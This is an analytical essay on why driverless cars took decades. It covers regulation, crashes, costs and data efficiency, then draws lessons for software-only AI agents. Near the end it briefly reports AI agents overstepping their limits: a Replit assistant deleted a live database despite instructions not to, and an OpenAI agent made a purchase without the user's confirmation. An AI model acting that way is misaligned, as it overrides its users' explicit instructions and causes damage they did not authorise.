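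Trucks are the clearest case of regulation holding the technology back. California banned driverless vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds, even for testing, until April 2026. *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that autonomous trucking advanced in Texas in the meantime. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* says California lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona. In August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak became the first companies to receive California permits to test autonomous trucks. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued days earlier to have the rules repealed.

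But California's ban could not delay driverless freight until a truck was good enough to drive itself. Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, eight years after Texas made them legal, and soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request. California's ban had therefore delayed driverless freight in the state by perhaps a year when it ended, and the delay will grow while companies complete their test miles. Companies could still develop the software in Texas during the ban.

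### How one crash can stop a programme

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

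Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the death, so a state with light rules could still act quickly. Uber resumed limited testing elsewhere that December and sold its self-driving division to Aurora in 2020. Uber later returned to self-driving with partners, and driverless tests began in the Bay Area in November 2026, according to *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026).

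Cruise was much further along when it failed. By autumn 2023 its cars had driven about 5 million driverless miles, not far behind Waymo's. On 10 August that year the Public Utilities Commission let both companies charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Six days later the city asked the commission to suspend both decisions.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash. The car dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

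Cruise's handling of the crash made its trouble with regulators much worse. Its staff met DMV officials the next day and played a video of the crash. The DMV later said it had not seen the part in which the car dragged the woman, but Cruise said it had played the full video. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that its staff never described the dragging aloud and that a poor internet connection may have interrupted the video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them.

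Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations in every state, although only California had ordered it to. It recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 the company returned to a few cities with human drivers and admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it since 2016. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

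Cruise's delays had overlapping technical, regulatory and financial causes. The pull-over was a software fault that Cruise could probably have fixed fairly quickly. The suspension delayed the use of its cars, and lasted as long as it did partly because officials no longer trusted the company. General Motors then decided that catching up wasn't worth the cost. A better-funded or more candid company might have recovered from the same crash.

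Waymo lost a smaller permission in November 2026, when the DMV barred its driverless cars from California's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 south of San Francisco on 5 November, and in a separate incident a car had tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic on another freeway. The DMV issued the ban on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo said that nobody was hurt. The order applies only in California, but the company stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

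The delay from California's freeway ban on Waymo came mainly from the cars' limitations rather than from regulation. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of construction zones, changed its software and resumed the rides from late July. The DMV imposed the ban because the cars kept making the same mistake. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), Waymo must now show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes to regain permission.

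### Why Tesla keeps drivers in its Bay Area cars

Tesla carries paying passengers in the Bay Area under the same permit as a limousine company, with an employee behind the wheel. It can't legally remove the driver because, as of March 2026, it had not applied for permission to run an autonomous service in California, according to EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026).

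Tesla (2026) argues in a filing with the commission that the arrangement is proper. FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system on the industry's scale, so a human must monitor it at all times, and California law excludes such systems from its definition of an autonomous vehicle. Tesla wants them to stay outside the commission's autonomous vehicle programmes, but says it would accept reasonable separate rules on training drivers and telling passengers about the software. It opposes Waymo's proposals to require a rider's consent before each trip and to stop companies from calling a Level 2 service a "robotaxi", arguing that the state already bans misleading advertising.

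Electrek objects that Tesla wants the reputation of a robotaxi company without the scrutiny. Tesla told the commission that quarterly reporting on Level 2 services would be "burdensome", while also claiming that the software makes crashes much less likely. If that claim is true, the data would help Tesla's case. Electrek also criticises Tesla for presenting its reliance on human supervision as an advantage over Waymo. Tesla noted in its filing that its cars completed all their rides during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, but they had human drivers, so this is weak evidence of how the software would have performed alone.

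Tesla seems to be right about the law, though its approach does hide useful evidence, as its critics say. But California's permits don't explain why Tesla still needed supervisors elsewhere. Texas did not require anyone in the car, yet Tesla kept a monitor in every Austin robotaxi for the first seven months. During that time, Tesla's own judgement of its software was evidently a tighter limit than the law.

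The rules may have delayed Tesla in California since January 2026, although it could have started the permit process years ago. Ten cars would take less than a month to drive the first 50,000 miles. The 25 million miles a day that Tesla's customers drive with FSD probably don't count towards the minimum California requires, because Tesla keeps the software in the Level 2 category, which isn't legally autonomous. Staying in that category also lets Tesla avoid the reporting duties.

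### What a driverless ride costs

A robotaxi company saves a driver's wages but has to buy the car, equip it and pay for everything a driver would otherwise do. It needs depots where staff charge, clean and repair the cars, as well as remote agents and people to collect stranded cars. The company has to pay many of these costs before it earns its first fare in a city.

Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California and gave 4.08 million rides in the third quarter of 2026, according to California's data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). No rider was on board for 47.9% of the miles, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. The average ride was 4.25 miles, but Waymo had to pay for about 8.2 miles of driving for each one.

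Suppose, using made-up figures, that a car and its sensors cost $100,000 and last five years. If the car drives 65,000 miles a year, roughly Waymo's recent average, the vehicle cost is about 31 cents per mile, or $2.51 for an average ride including empty miles. At the previous quarter's share of empty miles, the vehicle cost for a ride of the same length would be $2.22. The increase in empty driving adds 29 cents a ride, about as much as making the car 13% more expensive.

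A safety driver would cost far more. At $30 an hour and an average speed of 15 miles an hour, the driver adds $2 a mile, or about $16 a ride, so a company loses money on nearly every supervised ride. High costs can delay expansion, but they also give companies a strong reason to remove the driver as soon as they are willing to take the risk.

Remote help looks cheap by comparison. By Hubbard's count, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times for every 100 rides. If each stop took five minutes of an agent's time, this work would keep only six agents busy around the clock. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty across the country in February, so either the agents have a lot of spare time or most of their work involves cars that haven't stopped.

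The same figures are useful evidence about the cars' ability, since Waymo declined to tell Senator Markey how often its cars ask for help. Cars in California needed help at a stop 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 200 miles. The rate was the same in both quarters, although Waymo says its cars need less help as the software improves. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and the cars were probably driving in some new places.

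The data also suggest that a shortage of cars didn't limit Waymo's rides that summer. Mileage rose by 18% from the previous quarter while rides fell by 3%, and about 85% of the additional miles were empty. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new areas, and the freeway pause may have spread cars inefficiently. Rides recovered to a record 1.53 million in September. The August approval increased the number of census tracts in Waymo's filing from 1,796 to 6,298, but Waymo still has to pay for cars and depots before it can serve them all.

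Cost explains little of the delay before 2020. Google could afford many more test drivers than it employed, and General Motors spent billions without establishing a lasting service. Money mattered more once the software worked, because every additional robotaxi needs a vehicle, a charger and someone to clean it, even though copying the software costs almost nothing.

### Did the waiting slow the software down?

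The commission's long review in 2026 probably did little to limit the data that Waymo's engineers need. The review concerned paid rides, so Waymo could still test in the new areas with the DMV's permission, and its fleet drove more than 100 million miles elsewhere while it waited. California's truck ban was stricter because it also covered testing, but developers could test their trucks in Texas.

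The suspension of Cruise was different because the company's driverless mileage fell to zero within days and never recovered. Even if Cruise's engineers fixed the pull-over fault at once, they had no driverless fleet with which to find the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this mechanism, but here it applied to one company. Waymo, its main competitor, kept operating, and its driverless mileage grew roughly tenfold over about the next 18 months.

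The freeway ban could show how much driverless miles matter for learning. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and it has simulators and test tracks. If it fixes the construction-zone problem with these methods, driverless miles will have revealed the fault but won't have been needed to correct it. If the fault returns once the specialists leave, as it did after the summer's changes, that would support Waymo's view that supervised driving is no substitute for driverless driving.

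## If a teenager can learn to drive in months, why did machines need decades?

Regulation and cost slowed the spread of driverless cars, but they don't explain why the software needed millions of miles of practice when people need far less. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Any limit the world sets on how fast driving can be learned must therefore allow at least that pace. The forecasters attribute the machines' slowness to poor data efficiency. They expect this to improve as AI systems get more computing power and better algorithms and begin to help with their own development, and they see no reason for the improvement to stop at the human level.

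The argument has four steps:

1. People learn to drive with very little practice on the road.
2. Driving therefore doesn't require millions of miles of practice, and machines need them only because of how they learn.
3. Machines can become much more data-efficient.
4. The slow progress of self-driving therefore tells us little about how long future AI will need to learn other consequential tasks.

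One fast learner is enough to disprove a universal limit, so a lot depends on whether the comparison with teenagers is fair.

### How good is a new driver?

A parent in the passenger seat can see that a teenager drives passably, but 20 hours of practice is too little to show whether the teenager is safe. At 25 miles an hour, those 20 hours cover 500 miles. New drivers crash far more often per mile than experienced ones. Suppose, for illustration, that they have four times as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver. Waymo's benchmark for average drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so new drivers would have about 15, more than 20 times the rate of Waymo's cars. A learner with that rate would still have a better than 99% chance of driving 500 miles without an injury crash.

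Part of the gap between months and decades comes from using two different standards of driving. By the standard for a teenager, machines also learned fairly quickly. Google's team started in 2009, and in just under two years its software completed ten 100-mile routes with a person ready to take over. It took about ten more years to open a public service with nobody in the driver's seat.

New drivers also keep learning after they pass their test. Their crash rate falls over the first few years of driving alone, though some of that comes from growing up. Many American states restrict how late new drivers can drive and whom they can carry until they have more experience, much as a robotaxi company starts with a small operating domain. So people also become reliable partly by using the skill, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But an average American drives only about 65,000 miles in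 five years, while Waymo's software had driven more than 10 million miles, about 150 times as far, before its first driverless rides for customers.

### What the teenager already knows

A teenager has spent sixteen years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes people as "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". Pretraining is the broad training a model gets before it specialises, and fine-tuning is the shorter training for a particular task.

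The essay cites an experiment with a simple video game that people normally finished in under two minutes. When researchers disguised objects such as ladders and monsters, players needed more than 20 minutes. A learning program, tested on a smaller game, did about as well without most of these cues as with them, because it had never relied on them.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that self-driving cars have needed more data than a teenager, even if we count all sixteen years of the teenager's life. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much.

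Patel's range seems too high for Waymo's recordings. Someone awake for 16 hours a day accumulates about 93,000 hours of experience in sixteen years, and the 447,000 hours in Waymo's scaling study are only about five times that. The range fits Tesla's 10 billion supervised miles, which at 30 miles an hour would be about 3,600 times the teenager's total, but Tesla never uploaded most of that driving. It also fits Waymo's billions of simulated miles, which put nobody at risk. But a teenager spends very few of those 93,000 hours watching traffic, so hour for hour the fleet's recordings are much more relevant to driving.

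The objection that teenagers have relevant experience before they start driving changes the explanation for why they learn quickly, but it mostly supports the AI Futures Project's conclusion. Teenagers gain that experience without endangering anyone on the road. If software could gain something equivalent from videos, text and simulators, it wouldn't need a large fleet on public roads either, whether we call this better data efficiency or better preparation.

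No machine has fully matched how quickly a teenager learns to drive. In a comment on the LessWrong essay, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that no existing algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after spending the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds and watching videos. He thinks that if one could, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

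The essay's author replied that there was a 60% chance that a model needing more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If that means two years of continuous driving, it is about 17,500 hours, nearly 900 times what the fastest teenagers need. But at 30 miles an hour, that is about 525,000 miles, roughly a twentieth of what Waymo's software had driven before its first driverless rides.

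### Evolution, roads and the size of the brain

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, a motorcycle instructor raised another objection. To turn right on a motorcycle, a rider first has to steer slightly left. Learners do this without instruction, and usually don't believe it when someone tells them. The instructor suspects that they are connecting circuits already in the brain to new controls. If evolution supplied those circuits, a machine would start behind even if it learned from data as efficiently as a person. Someone replied that earlier skills, including driving in video games, could explain the head start equally well, and that an AI that had already learned to walk as a robot might have a similar head start.

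Patel doubts that evolution provides much finished skill, because the human genome is so small. It holds about 3 gigabytes, only 1% to 2% of which codes for proteins, while the largest AI models take up terabytes. He thinks evolution found good settings and goals for learning and left most of the learning to each lifetime. If he is right, engineers can be encouraged that they are looking for something compact, although evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find it.

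Roads also help new drivers, because engineers have spent a century fitting signs, signals and lane markings to human eyes and habits. A machine has to learn to read signs and markings that nobody designed for it.

Size may also matter. The brain has around 150 trillion connections between its cells. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. By this crude count, the brain is nearly 5,000 times bigger. Larger models generally learn more from the same data, and the LessWrong essay suggests the difference in size is probably a major reason self-driving needs so much data.

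Patel doubts that size can explain so large a gap. He relies on a formula for language models:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *L* is the error, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and *E* is a floor. If a developer divides a computing budget well, the two fractions are roughly equal. An infinitely large model would remove the first fraction, so the second could double without increasing the error. With *β* at about 0.28, the developer could then use about a twelfth of the data. Patel estimates a roughly tenfold saving, which is small compared with a gap of thousands.

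The numbers for driving may differ, but Naumann and colleagues at NVIDIA got a similar result. Their larger network needed a little over a third of the data. A company can also train a large model even if the car's computer is too small to run it. Waymo does this, then teaches smaller models to imitate the large one. The onboard computer may still limit how well the car can eventually drive, as it seems to have done for older Teslas.

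### Is driving software becoming more data-efficient?

AI as a whole is using computing power more efficiently. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls severalfold each year, perhaps tenfold or more. But it suggests that most of this drop may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Patel likewise questions whether AI has learned to get much more from each example. If they are right, the general trend only weakly supports the AI Futures Project's third step, because a developer who improves a model by finding better driving data still needs someone to record that data.

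The most direct evidence about driving comes from general models. In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Google's Gemini at Waymo to turn camera images, a route instruction and the car's recent movement into a path written as text. They first used nuScenes, a public dataset with about six hours of driving, and measured how far the planned path strayed from the human driver's over three seconds. The average error was 0.37 metres when the network started from random values, 0.32 when it started from Gemini, and 0.29 when it had also trained on Waymo's own recordings.

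Gemini's general knowledge therefore helped more than Waymo's extra driving data. But this is a weak test, because a much simpler network that used only the car's own motion, without camera input, scored 0.35, better than the full model without Gemini.

The result is more striking on a harder test, with plans up to five seconds ahead. Hwang and colleagues built one version of their system on Gemini and another on PaLI, a different general model from Google.

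| General model | Error at five seconds, trained on 572 hours of driving | Error after also training on 203,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| PaLI | 0.797 m | 0.680 m |
| Gemini | 0.681 m | 0.610 m |

The Gemini version did as well with 572 hours of driving as the PaLI version did with about 355 times as much. On this measure, a better general model made up for more than 200,000 hours of driving. This is good evidence for the AI Futures Project's view that how much driving a system needs depends heavily on what it has learned elsewhere.

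However, the extra driving cut the Gemini version's error by 10%, and performance was still improving when Hwang and colleagues ran out of data. The tests were also open-loop, and their averages mostly reflect ordinary driving, whereas the long delay before driverless service came largely from rare situations.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) focuses on difficult driving cases. NVIDIA started with a general model trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video, meant to teach physical common sense. It then trained the model to give the cause of each driving decision before planning a path. The model was up to 12% more accurate in challenging cases than a version that only planned the path. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. It also drove successfully on city streets, taking about a tenth of a second to plan.

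This comparison measures the benefit of reasoning, not of starting from a general model, and the reasoning required new labels. Still, it suggests that a system can learn more from a recording if its training includes why the driver acted as well as what the driver did.

### Driving in an unfamiliar city

People usually need little practice to drive in a new city, so software that learned the way people do should also need little. Tests of self-driving software in cities that were not in its training data have given mixed results.

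*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tested three methods in four simulated towns after training them in only one. They completed an average of 14.3%, 6.8% and 5.8% of their tasks. The paper's own method, which uses a vision-language model during training, scored lowest, although it collided at less than half the speed of the other two. A vision-language model's general knowledge evidently doesn't make up for driving experience limited to one small town.

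Variety in training data seems to help more than quantity. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) compared models on recordings from unfamiliar American cities. A model trained on 63,000 scenarios from several places did better than one trained on 200,000 from a single place. The task was to pick out complex situations rather than to drive, but the result suggests that some of the miles self-driving cars logged were redundant. A fleet that collected the same number of miles in more cities might have learned faster.

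Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, went further and used no driving data from the new city. They trained a network to imitate drivers in Boston, then tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its destination in 42% of nine-second scenes. The researchers then gave it Singapore's road map, speed limits and typical traffic density, and trained it further through self-play. Its success rate rose to more than 90%, and its driving became more like that of real Singapore drivers.

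The network got lost or stuck in nearly one of every ten nine-second scenes, and a learner who did that would not pass a driving test. It was also given the positions of nearby vehicles instead of having to detect them. But the experiment shows that software can adapt to a very different city without anyone first recording how people drive there. Wang and colleagues contrast this with Wayve's large models, which transfer to similar cities but need new recordings where traffic is very different.

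### What would faster learning change?

Even big gains in data efficiency might save less time than they seem to. The hypothetical developer's rounds of driving triple in size every 18 months, so going from 1,000 miles to the 100 million its software needs takes about 16 years. If the software became 100 times as data-efficient, it would need only 1 million miles, but that would still take more than nine years. Another hundredfold improvement would cut the wait to about three. Because each round is bigger than the last, most of the miles come near the end, and removing them saves only the last few rounds. A machine that could learn from a teenager's 500 miles would have no wait, since the first round would be enough.

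A machine that learned to drive as quickly as a teenager would be a counterexample to the claim that driving software needs road miles for training data. It would also handle many unforeseen situations, because a learner with good general knowledge can respond sensibly to a burning car even if it has never seen one. But it might not have prevented Waymo's cars from honking in the parking lot or the backlog of requests during the San Francisco power cut. Those problems came from many cars acting together, and an excellent human driver wouldn't have foreseen them either.

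However quickly its software learned to drive, a fleet needs about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. People get a licence after a few miles with an examiner. That is too short a distance to reveal a crash rate, but experience with millions of earlier drivers lets examiners assume that someone who handles several junctions sensibly will handle others, recognise a child in an unusual costume, and want to stay alive.

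Regulators can't yet assume the same of software. It may handle thousands of junctions well and still fail to stop for a school bus, and a fault in one version affects every car that runs it. If several data-efficient systems built up good records, regulators might trust the next one sooner, but the first systems would still have to drive enough miles to establish those records.

The AI Futures Project goes too far when it says that claims about decade-long feedback loops just assume AI can't become more data-efficient. The loops could stay slow even if software learned to drive in an afternoon, because companies would still need to prove it was safe and get permission to deploy it.

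Narayanan and Kapoor's answer has the opposite weakness. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they decline to reply point by point to the AI Futures Project, which they think mostly talks past them. They prefer moderated conversations, and have debated Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind AI 2027. They argue more generally that many limits on AI are external, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. That is true of the need to prove a car is safe and get permission to operate it. But data efficiency is part of a system's design, and improving it would directly shorten the feedback loop that they blamed for self-driving cars taking two decades.

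Narayanan was more open to this possibility in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI. They discussed what would happen if skills learned from games, code and simulations carried over to tasks where data are hard to collect. Narayanan said that such strong transfer, or truly convincing simulation, would count against his thesis. He added that the consequences of errors matter separately from the difficulty of collecting data.

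By that standard, the results from Gemini and Singapore are evidence against the thesis, though they come only from recorded scenes and simulators. The evidence would be stronger if a newcomer trained a general model on a few thousand hours of driving and then matched Waymo's crash record. The newcomer would still need millions of miles on the road to show that it had matched that record.

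## What does the slow arrival of driverless cars imply for software-only AI?

Software-only AI does all its work on computers, such as proving theorems, writing code or paying a company's invoices. It might become dependable much faster than driving software did, because a developer can copy it almost for free and most of its mistakes injure nobody. But a faulty program can expose millions of people's private data, and a sent email cannot be taken back, so some computer work may have more in common with driving than with chess.

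### Five features of a task

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to tasks that are hard to simulate and where errors have serious consequences. Five features help show which kinds of computer work meet those conditions. In the table, office agents are AI systems that send email, book travel or make payments for someone.

| Feature | Driving | Mathematics | Coding | AI research | Office agents |
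|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one error | Possibly a death | Some computing time | Small in testing, sometimes huge in a live system | Computing time, or a false conclusion | Anything from embarrassment to a large wrong payment |
| Can someone undo an attempt? | No | Yes | Yes before release, sometimes afterwards | Usually | Often not |
| Can a computer check success? | Partly | Yes, if the proof is formal | Partly, with tests | Only if there is a number to improve | Rarely |
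| Can practice run faster than real time? | Only in simulation | Yes | Yes | Small experiments can, but large training runs take weeks | Only on copies of real systems |
| Does the work need a licence? | Often | No | Rarely | No | In some professions |

Mathematics is the software-only task least like driving. If an AI system writes a proof in a formal language, a proof checker can test every step. A failed proof harms nobody, and the system can try again at once. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but they can do that before the system starts work.

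Coding is almost as convenient while the code stays on a developer's machine, because an agent can run the tests, read the error messages and try again. However, tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Once the program is in use, it has to handle unexpected data, old computers and people trying to break in.

Office agents are the most similar to driverless cars. They deal with other people, whose reactions are hard to simulate, and no program can reliably judge whether a delicate letter to a client was good.

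Automatic checking matters so much because it lets an unreliable system produce reliable results. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and its attempts are independent. With a perfect checker, it can make five attempts and keep one that passes, which gives it a 99.999% chance of success. Without a checker, it will get five such tasks right in a row only 59% of the time. Even a system that finds a proof in one attempt out of a hundred is useful, since 500 attempts give it a 99% chance of finding one, whereas a car gets only one attempt at each junction.

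### Counterparts to road miles

Driverless car developers used road miles to collect training data, discover unforeseen situations, prove safety and get permission to expand. Each kind of computer work needs some of these things from the outside world, but not necessarily all.

| Role of road miles | Mathematics | Coding | AI research | Office agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying training data | No users needed | Users' corrections, though tests can supply much of the feedback | Experts' judgements of finished projects | Records of how a workplace does things |
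| Revealing unforeseen situations | Very little | Faults that appear only in live systems | Methods that fail at a larger scale | Unusual requests and other people's reactions |
| Proving safety | The proof checker is enough | Tests, then a record in service | Other researchers repeating the work | A long record in service |
| Earning permission to expand | None needed | Customers' trust | The laboratory's own decision | Employers' trust, and sometimes a regulator's |

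In *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman takes Narayanan and Kapoor to mean that each round of AI progress must wait until the previous one is widely deployed. He quotes their point that organisations leave much of what they know unwritten, and that trade secrets and privacy keep other information out of training data. This is a good reason to expect office agents to need experience in real workplaces. But a new employee usually learns how an office works within weeks, so a data-efficient agent might not need long either.

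Newman also describes a program that Epic, a hospital software company, developed to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program seemed very accurate in internal testing, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Although it did all its work on a computer, Epic needed real hospitals to find out how badly it performed.

But the hospitals could have found this out without relying on the program, by running it in the background, as Tesla does in shadow mode, and comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients. This works well for predictions, because the outcome doesn't depend on the software's output. It works less well for an agent that negotiates with a supplier, because the supplier's next message depends on the agent's last one.

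Permission also matters for software that never touches the physical world. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes both bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars as protecting the status quo at the expense of progress. Such bans delay the use of legal AI, but they need not stop it from improving, because developers can still test it on old cases.

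Newman gives two replies that people who expect fast progress might make. The first is that developers may be able to perfect some sophisticated skills, such as coding, in the laboratory. The second is that an AI that becomes extremely good at those skills might also develop general abilities that help it learn other work with little feedback. The first reply fits coding well. The second is much less certain, but it matters more for the argument because most jobs lack a ready way to check the AI's work.

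### Does production software have to be as reliable as a car?

Karpathy told Patel that self-driving cars took so long partly because failures are so damaging, and that serious software has the same problem. A mistake in a casual project hardly matters, but a security flaw in a widely used product could leak hundreds of millions of people's Social Security numbers. In his view, the harm a software mistake can do is almost unlimited, so the march of nines applies to software as well.

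Patel added that running many copies of an agent makes the standard harder to meet. Suppose a coding agent makes one catastrophic mistake every seven years of work, about as often as he thinks a human driver makes a mistake. A company running 1,000 copies around the clock would have a catastrophe every two and a half days.

Some mistakes of this kind have already happened. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. A company can restore a deleted database if it has a backup, but it can't undo a leak of personal data.

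Karpathy is right about the worst cases, but engineers have more ways to catch a mistake in software than in driving. They can review the code, test it, release it to a few users and withdraw it if something goes wrong. A car has a fraction of a second to correct a bad decision. An agent's code therefore doesn't have to be as reliable as a car's steering if the review works. This advantage shrinks if agents produce code faster than anyone can review it.

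Patel offered other reasons to expect faster progress outside driving. Self-driving companies spent years teaching software to recognise objects and respond sensibly to unfamiliar scenes, which general models now do much better from the start. A car also needs a small, fast model on board, while most office work can be done by a larger, slower one in a data centre. Running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car. Karpathy doubted that general models start with as much of the needed ability as Patel thinks, but he accepted the economic point, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

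He still expected legal, insurance and social obstacles. People have disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them, and he thought AI agents would meet some equivalent. In that October 2025 interview he estimated that agents would need about a decade to work like employees. He based the estimate on his experience of earlier predictions in the field rather than a calculation.

### What forecasters have inferred from robotaxis

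Some sceptics treat robotaxis as evidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, is far off. Driving is a single skill that most adults learn. Companies have spent billions of dollars and collected enormous amounts of data, yet their cars still work only in certain places and need help from remote staff. If AI can't master driving, the sceptics argue, it can't be close to mastering everything else.

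The argument assumes that driving is easier than most intellectual work. That may be wrong, because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to make animals good at seeing and reacting quickly, and almost no time to make people good at algebra. Skills that come easily to people can be the hardest for machines, which researchers call Moravec's paradox. Driving also depends on constant vigilance more than most jobs do. Most of it is easy, and the driver's main task is to avoid a mistake in a few rare moments.

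In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while Waymo's cars were still driving into closed construction zones. This counts against the sceptics' assumption that AI must master driving before it masters intellectual work that looks harder. The sceptics still have a reasonable point about unsupervised work, because a system that proves remarkable theorems can be a poor choice to manage accounts without supervision.

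Tesla has now carried customers without a supervisor, so sceptics went too far when they took its huge fleet as proof that more data would not make cars driverless. The small computers in its cars also make Tesla a poor test of what larger models could do.

One AI researcher made a more measurable forecast in 2016, when he began betting at even odds that the public would be able to use self-driving ride services in ten US cities by July 2023. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60%. He lost, and later thought that 30% to 40% would have been more sensible, but that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. Waymo passed ten cities during 2026, two and a half to just over three years after the deadline, depending on whether cities with a waiting list count.

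His next forecast was more accurate. In July 2023 he thought the service would probably take another two and a half years, until the start of 2026, to reach ten of the country's 50 largest cities. A technology can miss one predicted date and still arrive roughly on time for the next, so the late milestone is only weak evidence that other AI forecasts are decades too early.

The bets also suggest that, contrary to the common story, not everyone was too optimistic about self-driving cars. Nearly everyone he consulted in 2016 thought his odds were too high, and the few who worked on the technology said so most strongly. By contrast, when he gave AI that could transform the economy a 30% chance of arriving by 2033, in 2023, the researchers he most respected thought that was too low. Investors and Elon Musk were much more confident about self-driving cars than many of the engineers, so the lesson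 of the self-driving case depends on which experts were wrong.

### Measuring progress in driving and other skills

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has tried to compare progress in driving with progress in software using a measure called the time horizon. An AI system with a one-hour time horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human professional an hour.

To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve relating success to task length. If *p* is the chance of success, *t* the length of the task and *h* the time horizon, then

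*p*/(1 − *p*) = e<sup>*β* log<sub>2</sub>(*h*/*t*)</sup>

When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. The number *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's own software tests gave an average *β* of about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this approach to published scores from other fields. In software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best systems had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Systems that operate a computer by looking at the screen had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, but growing at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's FSD took about 20 months to double.

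If those rates held for five years, a skill that doubled every four months would improve about 33,000-fold, while Tesla's software would improve eightfold. Even a big error in the driving estimate might not remove that difference.

METR needed a different method for Tesla. It took the average distance between disengagements (when the software stopped driving or the customer took over) from a website that combines surveys with two tracking apps. It weighted city and highway miles equally and converted distance into time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. It then multiplied the average time by ln 2, or about 0.69, because a system that fails at a constant rate has a 50% chance of failing within that fraction of its average time between failures.

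The data have some weaknesses. Customers may use FSD mainly where they expect it to work, and they often take over for reasons other than danger. METR had no suitable data from Waymo, which it thought was probably far ahead. Many of the other figures are also rough, and for some tests a METR researcher estimated the human times from his own attempts at similar problems.

More fundamentally, the horizon means something different in driving. A four-hour programming task is usually harder than a four-minute one because it has more parts that must fit together. A four-hour drive is mostly a series of short tasks, each about as hard as the last. Both horizons therefore measure how long a system can go without a mistake, but the software horizon also measures how complicated a problem it can solve.

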